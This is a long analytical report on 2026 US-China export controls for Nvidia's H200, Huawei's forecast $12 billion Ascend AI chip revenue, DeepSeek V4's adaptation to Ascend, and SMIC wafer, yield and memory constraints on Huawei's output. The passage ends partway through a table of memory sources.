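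DeepSeek received a similar approval, according to Reuters' *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*. The industry and commerce ministries had approved all four companies, and one source said the planning commission was deciding the conditions.

A fifth source told Reuters that the licence conditions were too restrictive and that customers were not turning the licences into purchase orders. This seems to conflict with the other sources' statement that officials had not yet settled the terms, unless the fifth source was describing a draft. Huang told reporters in Taipei on 29 January that Nvidia had not heard of any approvals and that he believed China was still finalising the licence.

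In May the New York Times reported that the Chinese government had not yet approved any purchases (reposted by World Trade Scanner as *China Holds Back Nvidia AI Chip Purchases Despite Trump-Xi Summit*, 2026). The January reports seem to contradict this, probably because the ministries agreed in principle but final permission never came. Reuters' reports of the approvals also did not mention any change to the customs order.

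### Delays on both sides, February to May

The American permission was not yet usable in early February either. About two weeks earlier, Washington had offered to license sales to ByteDance, but Nvidia had not accepted the conditions, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. The main sticking point was the requirement to verify who would use the chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*. Nvidia said it was only an intermediary between the government and the customers who would have to comply. On 10 February, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a hearing that Nvidia "must live with" the terms, which his department had worked out with the State Department, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026).

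Later that month David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said Washington had approved "small amounts" for customers in China, but Nvidia had earned nothing from them and did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports (Ma, *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China*, China Daily, 2026). So even if Beijing had lifted every restriction in February, Nvidia could have shipped only a small number of chips.

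On 17 March Huang said that Nvidia now had the approvals it needed from both governments. Nvidia had told one Chinese company that it could place orders, but a source there did not know whether Beijing had given final approval, according to a Reuters report reposted by LexisNexis.

Lutnick contradicted Huang at a Senate hearing on 22 April, saying that the Chinese government had not let companies buy the chips because it wanted to keep their investment focused on domestic industry. Sources in Reuters' *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China* blamed disagreements over the terms in both countries. In a letter included in his office's *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026), Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, asked Lutnick to explain the discrepancy and to say how many chips the department had licensed and how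 many had shipped by 30 April.

Huang and Lutnick may both have described the situation as they saw it. Nvidia could have read the January approvals as permission, while the missing conditions or the customs order still prevented delivery. Lutnick's statement on whether any chips had moved agrees with Peters' testimony and the mid-May press reports.

In February both the American and Chinese governments had been holding up H200 sales, but by May the United States had largely cleared the way and the obstacle was mostly in Beijing. The ten or so approved buyers, including the online retailer JD.com, could each take up to 75,000 chips, less than the 100,000 reported in August. Ten buyers using their full allowance could have bought 750,000 chips. Lenovo confirmed that it had permission to sell H200s in China under Nvidia's licence, according to Quartz (2026).

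### The May summit

Trump's visit to Beijing, first planned for April, took place in mid-May. Huang was not on the original list of delegates but boarded Air Force One during a refuelling stop in Alaska, which raised hopes of a breakthrough.

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the two sides had not discussed chip export controls and that China would decide for itself about the H200, according to Bloomberg's *Greer* (2026). Trump told reporters on the flight home that the subject had come up. "They chose not to, they want to try to develop their own," he said of the Chinese, adding that "something could happen" later. The accounts are compatible if the leaders mentioned H200 purchases but did not discuss US export controls in general.

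A week later Nvidia said it still did not know whether it would sell the H200 in China, according to Caixin's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026). Kessler's testimony in July was the first official American confirmation that any had shipped, according to Financial News' *U.S. Commerce Department Says Only Tiny Number of NVIDIA H200 Chips* (2026). If the summit changed Beijing's policy, the change was not visible for weeks.

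### Domestic chips where the state pays

The government had already restricted foreign chips more tightly in projects it funds. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that new data centres with any state funding had to use only domestic AI chips. Authorities had ordered projects less than 30 percent complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Unlike the proposed ratio for private buyers, this was an order, though it also came as guidance without a published text.

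Other measures also favored Chinese chips and equipment. In December, the state newspaper Economic Daily wrote that domestic AI chips had entered official procurement lists, according to *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a review of Chinese commentary by Wang and Delach, two student analysts at Georgetown University. Reuters reported that companies building chip factories in China had to show that at least half of their equipment came from Chinese suppliers.

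The data-centre rule left a large gap because ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, the main customers for the H200, build much of their computing capacity with their own money. To influence what they bought, Beijing needed either a quota or the kind of pressure it applied in January.

### What Chinese officials said in public

Chinese spokespeople did not confirm or explain the restrictions. When reporters asked about the January pause, Liu Pengyu of the Chinese embassy in Washington said that China was committed to "basing its national development on its own strengths" and was willing to cooperate on stable supply chains. On 15 January a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry about Trump's approval of H200 sales and the 25 percent charge. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said only that China had "made clear its position more than once", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson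 Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on January 15, 2026* (2026).

Two weeks later, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry to confirm the first approvals. Guo Jiakun, another spokesperson, referred the question to the "competent authorities" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 29, 2026*, 2026). Those were presumably the ministries that did not answer Reuters. According to Reuters' sources, officials did not give the companies reasons either. Any account of Beijing's motives therefore has to rely on officials' actions, state media reports and outsiders' inferences.

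### Beijing's motives

Self-reliance is the motive with the most direct evidence. Officials proposed tying H200 purchases to domestic chips, told companies to consider domestic chips first, and reserved state-funded data centres for them, all of which would increase sales for Chinese chipmakers. Wang and Delach found the same concern in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, which warned in July 2025 that Nvidia used CUDA to lock in its customers. A domestic chipmaker needs large customers to pay for its next design and find faults in its software, and would lose many of those customers if the H200 were freely available.

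American officials also favour self-reliance as the explanation for China's refusal, but they are not neutral. The Trump administration argues that selling the H200 discourages Chinese companies from catching up. This explanation supports that argument because it implies that Beijing also thinks the H200 would hold its industry back. It also draws attention away from the American conditions that delayed sales in February.

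Self-reliance does not explain a total stop to H200 imports. The Decoder, citing The Information's sources, reported that officials regarded American chips as a stopgap until domestic manufacturers caught up. Chinese state media acknowledged the shortage of computing power, and Securities Times wrote that chips such as the H100 and H200 were still preferred for training. The approvals for 400,000 chips suggest that officials wanted to ration the H200 so that the biggest AI developers could train their models without abandoning domestic suppliers.

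Chinese commentators also feared another American cut-off like the one that hit the H20. Economic Daily argued in December that a temporary loosening could not restore trust. *Why U.S. chip policy on China is flawed and unstable* (2026), in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, described the American approach as "yes-then-no" and now "sort of" yes again. The fear is reasonable, since the January rule lets officials refuse any application.

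On its own, the fear of a US cut-off should have encouraged buying. A chip already installed in Shanghai keeps working after Washington stops further exports, so a company that expects a cut-off is better off stockpiling. Beijing reportedly paused orders in January to prevent such stockpiling. The fear makes more sense as a worry about software, because a company that builds all its programs on CUDA would need new Nvidia chips every few years and might not be able to get them.

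Security worries probably affected who could buy the chips more than whether anyone could. The Cyberspace Administration's complaint about the H20 in July 2025 led People's Daily to ask how China could trust Nvidia without convincing proof that its chips were safe. The H200 raised a further problem because each shipment passes through the United States for testing before reaching the customer. Abdullahi, in *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*, listed this route among the things Beijing would have to accept. Officials considered keeping the H200 out of finance, energy, government and the military, as one would expect if they feared spying or remote shutdown. But they also conditionally approved purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, whose services hold data on hundreds of millions of Chinese people. They would be very unlikely to do this if they believed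 the chips contained a working backdoor.

Some analysts saw the stop as a bargaining tactic. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group told Reuters in January that Beijing was testing what larger concessions it could win on American technology controls. McGuire thought Beijing believed it had leverage because it saw Washington as desperate to sell. The timing was consistent with this view, since Trump was due to visit in the spring. Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) described the late-January approvals as a sign of better relations before the trip.

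Chinese commentators offered a cruder version of the theory, linking the stop to the American seizure on 20 December of a tanker carrying Venezuelan oil to China. The day before the seizure, Jin Canrong, a professor at Renmin University, had called Trump's offer a good opportunity. On 25 December, according to Asia Times, he said China might not need the H200 after all. But officials had been considering limits on H200 purchases since at least 10 December, so the seizure can at most have hardened a policy they were already discussing.

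The summit is the best test of the theory that Beijing was holding back purchases to bargain for looser controls, and it counts against that theory. The meeting was the obvious place to ask, but Greer said the controls did not come up. A private understanding is possible. In April, Lutnick backed away from a pledge to restore the "affiliates rule", which would restrict American technology exports to thousands of Chinese companies, and he called it part of the balance of the wider trade agreement. But Washington had suspended that rule in November 2025, a month before Trump offered China the H200.

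## Huawei's $12 billion of orders, reported in May 2026

On 1 May 2026, two weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing, the Financial Times reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips that year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. No H200 had yet reached a Chinese buyer. The newspaper's sources based the forecast on orders Huawei had already received, most of them for the Ascend 950PR, according to the Reuters summary *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (Arámburo, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

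### The status of the figure

An order becomes revenue only when the supplier delivers, so the $12 billion is what Huawei expected to deliver and bill by the end of December, according to unnamed sources cited by the Financial Times. Because full shipments of the 950PR were due to start only in the second half of the year, most of the money was still to come when the article was published. The total would fall if production fell short and rise if prices increased.

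The $7.5 billion for 2025 also comes from unnamed sources. Growth from $7.5 billion to $12 billion is exactly 60 percent, but Arámburo wrote "at least 60%", so the sources may have considered $12 billion a cautious estimate. Huawei's published accounts cover the whole group, and IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei FY2025* reports that group revenue grew by only 2.2 percent in 2025. If the sources were right, Huawei's AI chip business was growing far faster than the rest of the company.

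Zijing Wu's Financial Times article linked the growth to a surge in 950PR orders and Nvidia's difficulties in China, according to Ben's Bites' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*.

### The buyers

The earliest large plan came from ByteDance. TechNode (2025), citing the Chinese outlet Icsmart, reported in late December that ByteDance intended to spend more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) on Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025. The first order was reportedly worth tens of billions of yuan, with deliveries due soon. ByteDance had run short of computing power after losing access to Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, while usage of its Doubao chatbot and Volcano Engine cloud business was growing fast.

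If ByteDance ordered everything it planned to, its orders would account for almost half of the $12 billion. The plan predates the January 2026 customs order against the H200. ByteDance was reportedly ready to spend 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in the same year if China allowed it, so at that point it apparently wanted Ascend chips in addition to H200s.

Huawei sent samples of the 950PR to customers in January. On 27 March, two people familiar with the matter said the tests had gone well and that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to place orders, according to Reuters' *Huawei's new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026). The Information was the first to report bulk orders for the chip, in *DeepSeek's New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei*, published a few weeks before the model's release in late April. Five people with direct knowledge of the purchases said Alibaba, ByteDance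 and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of units between them.

By 29 April the same three companies were approaching Huawei about new orders, three people told Reuters. Two of those people said cloud companies and firms that rent out AI chips were also trying to buy, but did not name any. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* listed Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent among the customers behind the forecast.

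No report gave the number of chips each company ordered, and none of the companies confirmed an order. Huawei, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent did not respond to Reuters' questions in April. But ByteDance probably bought on a large scale, because three people told Reuters in September that Huawei was its largest domestic supplier, ahead of the smaller Chinese chipmakers Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX.

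### Checking the total against units and prices

Two of Reuters' sources said in March that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 950PRs in 2026. They expected the standard version to cost about 50,000 yuan per card and a premium version with faster memory to cost about 70,000 yuan. In September, two people told Reuters that the card had sold for roughly 60,000 yuan at the start of the year.

The $12 billion was worth between 81 and 87 billion yuan, depending on whether one uses the exchange rate in Reuters' September report or the one in its March report. The planned 950PRs would bring in much less:

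750,000 × 50,000 yuan = 37.5 billion yuan

750,000 × 70,000 yuan = 52.5 billion yuan

Huawei would have to charge at least 107,000 yuan per card to reach $12 billion from the 950PR alone. The forecast must therefore include other products, most likely the older 910C. In September 2025 Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei to Double Output of AI Chip as Nvidia Wavers in China* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has enough memory in stock for only about 430,000. Reuters' sources said a 910C board cost about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026.

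| Product | Units in 2026 | Price at start of year | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 60,000 yuan | 45.0 billion yuan |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 90,000 yuan | 38.7 billion yuan |
| Both | 1,180,000 | | 83.7 billion yuan |

The total falls between 81 and 87 billion yuan. The 950PR accounts for 54 percent of it, consistent with the Financial Times' report that most of the orders were for that chip. Using Bloomberg's figure of 600,000 units for the 910C would raise that chip's revenue to 54 billion yuan, more than the 950PR's, and the total to 99 billion.

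The forecast is plausible, but the close match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out the 950DT, which is due in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026 and assumes a price of around $20,000, which would add $6.4 billion. At the price of more than 250,000 yuan that Reuters reported in September, they would add 80 billion yuan and nearly double the total. The sources for the May report probably counted few 950DTs, either because customers had not ordered them yet or because Huawei did not expect to deliver many before the new year.

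Huawei also keeps some of its Ascend chips for its own cloud business, and large customers usually pay less than the quoted price. Dividing $12 billion by the 1.5 million chips of all types that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 gives $8,000 per chip. The same calculation for 2025, with $7.5 billion and 800,000 chips, gives about $9,400. A fall of this size is reasonable for a company adding a cheaper product to its range.

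The reported orders are harder to reconcile with each other than with the total. At 60,000 yuan each, ByteDance's 40 billion yuan would buy 667,000 cards, or 89 percent of the planned 950PR output, leaving about 83,000 for Alibaba, Tencent and other buyers. Either ByteDance planned to buy other Ascend models as well, or it could not have received all the chips it wanted.

### Why private companies had avoided Ascend

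Industry sources told Reuters that before 2026, Huawei had struggled to sell the 910C in large numbers to big private technology companies, despite a government campaign for domestic chips. Having to switch from Nvidia's CUDA software was a likelier obstacle than the hardware, since the 910C has twice the memory bandwidth of the newer 950PR.

Three people with knowledge of the companies' plans told Reuters that customers were much happier with the 950PR because it worked better with CUDA and responded faster, though its gain in raw computing power over the 910C was small. The sources did not say which models the customers had tested, how many chips they had used or how the results compared with Nvidia's. Tests that had "gone well" could range from a small trial of one chatbot to a long run on live traffic, so the test results are weaker evidence than the orders that followed.

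One likely reason the 950PR responds faster than the 910C, despite having half the memory bandwidth, is that it supports 4-bit numbers and the 910C does not. A 4-bit weight takes up a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one, so the 950PR can read 3.2 trillion weights per second at 1.6 TB/s, while the 910C reads 1.6 trillion 16-bit weights per second at 3.2 TB/s. Another likely reason is that the 950PR's design favours prefill, the stage that must finish before a user sees any output.

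The timing also helped Huawei. Chinese technology companies were shifting from developing models to running them for customers, and the spread of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, sharply increased demand for chips to run models, according to Reuters. An agent carries out a task in many steps and often sends the model a long history at each one, which creates a lot of prefill work. Companies could use the 950PR for that work even if they still needed Nvidia chips for training.

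### How the new software eases the move from CUDA

Most developers write AI models in PyTorch, a free programming framework. PyTorch breaks a model into standard operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. On an Nvidia chip, CUDA supplies a small program, called a kernel, to carry out each operation. On an Ascend chip, software called torch_npu redirects the operation to a kernel in CANN, as Yu explains. A model that uses only standard operations can therefore move to Ascend with few changes.

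Large companies rarely use only standard operations. A company that answers millions of questions a day can save a lot of money with a faster kernel, so its engineers write their own in CUDA. These kernels do not run on Ascend, and translating them line by line gives poor results. An Ascend core has separate units for matrix multiplication, simpler arithmetic and moving data between memories, and the programmer has to keep all three busy.

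Huawei has responded with CANN Next, a newer version of its software. In CUDA, a programmer splits a job into many small threads and groups them into blocks. CANN Next lets programmers write in much the same style but sets the number of threads and the size of the blocks to suit Huawei's Ascend chips, according to the technology site Wccftech.

This reduces the work of moving, but a company still has to adapt, test and tune its kernels. It also depends on other people's software. Huawei's vLLM plug-in, which Yu had to patch, offers only some of the CUDA version's features, and these vary by release. A customer who needs a missing feature may have to wait for Huawei to add it or write it themselves.

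### DeepSeek V4 as a test case

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in late April 2026. Huawei said the same week that V4 could run on its whole range of Ascend "supernodes", machines that link many chips together. Reuters described V4 as optimised specifically for Huawei's chips and called this a strategic shift away from American hardware. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), supports a narrower claim.

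V4 comes in two sizes, Pro with 1.6 trillion weights and Flash with 284 billion. Both are "mixture-of-experts" models, in which much of the network is split into many smaller parts called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Pro uses 49 billion weights per token, which saves a lot of arithmetic, but all of its weights still have to be in memory. Even at 4 bits per weight, Pro would need 800 GB, or at least seven 950PRs with 128 GB each.

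The experts therefore sit on different chips, and the chips must constantly send tokens to each other. In each expert layer, the system:

1. sends each token to the chips that hold its experts;
2. does the first part of the experts' calculation;
3. does the second part;
4. sends the results back and combines them.

If the chips carry out these steps one after another, the arithmetic units are idle during the first and last, so DeepSeek's engineers split the experts into small groups, or "waves". While the chips calculate one wave, they receive the tokens for the next and return the results of the previous one. The whole process runs in a single large kernel.

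DeepSeek tested this part of V4 on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. For ordinary inference, the new kernel was 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong version that did not combine the steps, and it was up to 1.96 times as fast where quick responses mattered most. These figures compare two ways of programming a chip. *DeepSeek-V4* gives one range for both platforms, so a customer cannot use it to work out how many 950PRs would replace an H200. DeepSeek published the CUDA version of the kernel but not the Ascend one.

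The engineers also worked out how fast the links between chips must be for the method to work. For each token sent to an expert, a chip performs 6*hd* operations, where *h* is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token and *d* is the internal width of the expert. It sends 3*h* bytes: one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. The chip can hide the communication behind the arithmetic as long as

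computing speed ÷ link bandwidth ≤ 6*hd* ÷ 3*h* = 2*d*

For V4-Pro, the limit, 2*d*, is 6,144 operations per byte. At 8 bits, the 950PR performs 919 trillion operations per second and its links carry 2 TB per second, which gives a ratio of about 460. The H200's ratio is about 2,200. Both are far below the limit, at least while the tokens travel over these links rather than the slower network between machines. The 950PR's faster links, its main advantage over the H200, therefore bring little benefit here.

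V4 also suits weaker chips because it needs less memory and arithmetic for long contexts. During a conversation, a model stores intermediate results for every token so far, known as the KV cache, and rereads them as it writes. With a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro's cache is 10 percent of the size that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, required, and it does 27 percent as much arithmetic per token. These savings help most on chips with limited memory bandwidth, such as the 950PR.

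#### Inference, with little evidence of training

The evidence for Ascend in DeepSeek's report concerns inference. One test case, reinforcement learning, is part of training, but the stage the kernel speeds up is inference, in which the model writes trial answers. Reuters reported that Huawei also spoke of adapting its machines for "V4 inference".

DeepSeek's description of its training software suggests that it trained V4 on Nvidia chips. The engineers say they divided calculations among "stream multiprocessors", Nvidia's name for the cores of its chips, and replaced the atomicAdd instruction so that repeated training runs would give identical results. They also checked their kernels against versions written by hand in Nvidia's CUDA. This doesn't prove which chips trained V4, but it would be odd if DeepSeek had done most of the training on Ascend.

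Other developers have since used Ascend to train V4 further. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes full-parameter post-training of the V4 models on an Ascend SuperPOD. Post-training adjusts a finished model for particular tasks and usually takes much less computing power than training one from scratch.

#### Adapting V4 to Ascend

V4's unusual design would have produced hundreds of small operations, each with its own delay. DeepSeek's engineers combined most of them into larger kernels with TileLang, a programming language for AI chips that works at a higher level than CUDA. Adapting V4 to the Ascend 950 involved combining kernels, running several streams of work in parallel and storing numbers in fewer bits, according to TrendForce. The older Ascend A2 and A3 machines could also run both sizes of V4. Huawei optimised CANN alongside the model, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4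 AI as Huawei Jumps In*.

This was a joint project between a leading AI developer and a chipmaker with a strong incentive to make it succeed. It shows what Ascend can do with expert help, but an ordinary customer with its own model could expect much less support.

V4 was not exclusive to Huawei. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to optimise the model and did not offer the same to Nvidia or AMD. But by 25 April the model-serving program SGLang supported V4 on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, AMD's chips and NPUs, the category that includes Ascend, according to its publisher, LMSYS (2026). Cambricon had its own version ready on the day of release. DeepSeek's model card lists the required hardware as "N/A".

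The important change for Huawei's customers was that Ascend chips could run V4 on the day of its release. According to TrendForce, only Nvidia's chips had previously been able to run a major new model on release day, and other chips usually took months to catch up. A cloud company that relied on Ascend risked losing customers during those months. Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud both offered V4 on the first day.

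### The effect of V4 on orders

According to The Information, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent placed their bulk orders to prepare for V4, which they wanted to sell through their cloud services and build into their own apps. The price of the 950PR rose 20 percent in the weeks before the release. The further rush that Reuters described on 29 April came after the release.

Most of the $12 billion in orders was probably in place before V4's release, although some of the buyers had V4 in mind. The Financial Times published its report about a week after V4 came out, and its sources were counting orders Huawei had already received. Companies seldom negotiate billions of dollars' worth of hardware in a week. ByteDance's plan dates from December and the first customer tests from January. These dates do not support Tom's Hardware's claim that the demand came largely from the release. No source has put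 a number on the orders that came after the release.

V4 made Ascend a safer choice for companies that could not get enough Nvidia chips, because they now knew a popular model would run on it. It did not force anyone to buy Huawei's chips, since it worked on Nvidia's too. V4 also increased demand for chips of any make. DeepSeek let anyone use and modify it for free, so every cloud company could offer it, and they all needed hardware to do so.

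At launch, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost up to 12 times as much as Flash, which DeepSeek blamed on "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Digital Pakistan, citing Reuters. DeepSeek expected the price to fall considerably once Huawei's 950 supernodes shipped in large numbers in the second half of the year. In May it made a temporary 75 percent discount permanent, but did not say whether a better supply of Ascend chips was the reason.

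The discount lasted until 13 August, when DeepSeek released the final version of V4-Pro and raised its prices, according to Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026). The price of a million tokens of output rose from 6 yuan to 27 yuan during Chinese office hours, more than the 24 yuan DeepSeek had charged at launch before the discount. The 1,100 percent increase applied to input the system had already stored, which rose from 0.025 yuan to 0.3 yuan. Off-peak prices were half as high but still well above the old ones.

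The final version was better at agent tasks, which may justify part of the price increase. But a company with spare chips has little reason to charge double during the day, so DeepSeek was probably still short of computing power in August. The relief it had expected from Huawei either had not arrived or had not kept up with demand.

### The forecast since May

Huawei has neither confirmed the $12 billion nor published its own forecast. Its most direct public statement on sales came in September, when Eric Xu said that Ascend chips were now outselling Nvidia's in China. Huawei acknowledged that data on Nvidia's market share were hard to collect and that it had relied on figures it gathered itself, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), which cited The Register. The claim is easy to believe because Nvidia had put its own share at zero, but that also means it reveals little about how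 much Huawei sold.

Huawei also admitted at its annual conference on 17 September that it could not meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). It was keeping its chips mainly for the Chinese market and planned hardly any exports (HardverFokusz.hu, *Huawei*, 2026). Even the 910C, which private companies had been reluctant to buy a year earlier, had sold out by late August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026).

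Prices rose because demand exceeded supply. By September the 950PR cost more than 80,000 yuan and the 910C board more than 110,000, according to Reuters. Huawei had also raised the quoted price of the 950DT to above 250,000 yuan, an increase of 20 to 50 percent in two months, depending on the contract. A summary on a Ukrainian news site, *Huawei raised prices for its most powerful AI chip by 60%*, cited Bloomberg's sources for an increase of about 60 percent over the summer in the price of Huawei's most powerful accelerator. The summary still gave the $12 billion forecast.

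If Huawei sold all the chips in the table above at the September prices, they would bring in:

750,000 × 80,000 + 430,000 × 110,000 = 107.3 billion yuan

That is about $16 billion, a third more than the forecast, before counting any 950DTs. Huawei will earn less from these chips if customers who ordered in the spring pay the prices they agreed then. Reuters' sources blamed the price increase on the soaring cost of high-bandwidth memory, so Huawei's suppliers also receive much of the extra money. At the higher prices, Huawei could still reach $12 billion while delivering fewer chips than it planned.

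Huawei's results for 2026 are unlikely to appear before spring 2027, since it published its 2025 annual report in March 2026. They may not show AI chips separately.

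## What Huawei could make and deliver

The $12 billion forecast counted orders, which Huawei relied on several other companies to help fill. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, prints the circuits on silicon discs called wafers. Packaging firms join the dies cut from the wafers to memory, and the finished cards then go into servers. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into packaged Ascend processors. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) takes about three months on a similar process.

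A wafer SMIC started on 1 May 2026, the day the forecast appeared, would have become a finished processor around the new year. So, apart from chips built from older stock, Huawei's 2026 deliveries had to come from wafers SMIC started by about the end of April. The rush of orders after DeepSeek V4 could raise prices and lengthen the queue, but it came too late to add much to the year's output.

### Wafers without the newest machines

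Chipmakers print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto a wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can draw finer lines. US export controls keep these machines out of China, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines and exposes the finest layers several times. Each extra exposure takes up machine time and adds a chance of error. Huawei executive Richard Yu acknowledged in September that China was still developing its own EUV machines, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Epoch AI does not expect China's EUV machines to make a difference before 2030.

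SMIC makes the Ascend 950 series on its N+3 process, which fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) described a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3. SMIC had packed the transistors more densely than before, but the chip was still much less energy-efficient than foreign rivals.

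Estimates of SMIC's capacity vary widely. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. Tom's Hardware reported a plan to increase advanced production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of only 20,000. Tom's Hardware also put this year's capacity for a much broader group of processes at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month or more, so SemiAnalysis' figure may be too high.

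SMIC's accounts show strong demand but don't establish how many chips Huawei could make. The company used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised its prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Revenue reached another record, $3.19 billion, in the third quarter. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun credited faster growth in AI-related orders (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*). But his examples were power, memory and controller chips, and the results also cover SMIC's older processes.

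For its older chips, Huawei also had a stockpile of more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, which it obtained by getting around export controls, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. In 2025 SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to use them up within nine months, which would leave it dependent on Chinese factories. Huawei is also adding two plants of its own, though Tom's Hardware noted that their ownership was unclear.

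### How yield changes the total

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. A single speck or misprint can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random across the wafer, the yield is

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Epoch AI gives an example that assumes 70 percent of dies work for a 137 mm² phone chip. This figure, which is not a measurement from SMIC, corresponds to 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, only 18 percent of the Ascend 910C's dies would work, because each measures about 665 mm². Huawei cut the die size to about 400 mm² for the 950 series, which would raise the yield to 35 percent. Epoch AI thinks the higher yield was the likely reason for the change.

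A standard wafer, 300 mm across, has room for about 143 dies of 400 mm² after allowing for waste at the edge. Each Ascend 950 needs two working dies. Suppose that SMIC gives Huawei 5,000 wafers a month and that 80 percent of processors survive packaging, the rate Epoch AI assumed for earlier Ascend chips. The annual output is then:

5,000 × 12 × 143 × 0.35 ÷ 2 × 0.80 = 1.2 million processors

Each percentage point of yield adds about 34,000 processors a year. The table shows the same calculation for other yields and for 20,000 wafers a month, the most that SemiAnalysis thought Huawei would need.

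| Share of dies that work | 5,000 wafers a month | 20,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 million | 2.7 million |
| 35% | 1.2 million | 4.8 million |
| 50% | 1.7 million | 6.9 million |

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million 950-series processors in 2026. At a yield of 35 percent, that would take about 4,500 wafers a month. This is less than a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity on SemiAnalysis' figures, and less than a quarter if capacity is only 20,000 wafers a month. The calculation may understate the yield, since chipmakers can often switch off the faulty part of a die and sell it as a slower model. The lesser version of the 950PR in Huawei's Atlas 350 card could be one of these.

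But Huawei shares SMIC's advanced lines with many other customers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described manufacturing as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design. Huawei's own phones compete for the same lines, though Yu said in September that capacity was tight but covered the company's planned phone shipments. Wafer supply may well limit the smaller designers, but the evidence points more strongly to memory as Huawei's main limit.

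### Packaging

The two logic dies and the memory stacks sit side by side on a base with very fine wiring. A fault during assembly wastes dies and memory that have already passed their tests. If 80 percent of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have to start about 1.9 million to finish 1.5 million.

Packaging is one of the stronger parts of China's chip industry. Foreign chipmakers sent this work to Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades, and American controls cover relatively few of the tools for the newest bonding methods. Packaging is likely to become harder, because Huawei's plans for 2027 and 2028 rely mainly on putting more or larger dies into each package.

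### Memory

Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory the main limit on Huawei's production. The leading suppliers are the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix and the American company Micron, and the United States restricted sales of their memory to China in December 2024. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of them and would run out in 2026.

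China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory in volume. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from devoting 5,000 wafers a month to this memory at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's output and that a memory wafer takes five months to end up in a finished processor. With that lag, wafers started after July would be too late for processors finished in 2026.

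Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output for the year by working out how many processors each source of memory could support:

| Processor | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung stacks from the 2024 stockpile, which smuggling in 2025 helped to preserve |
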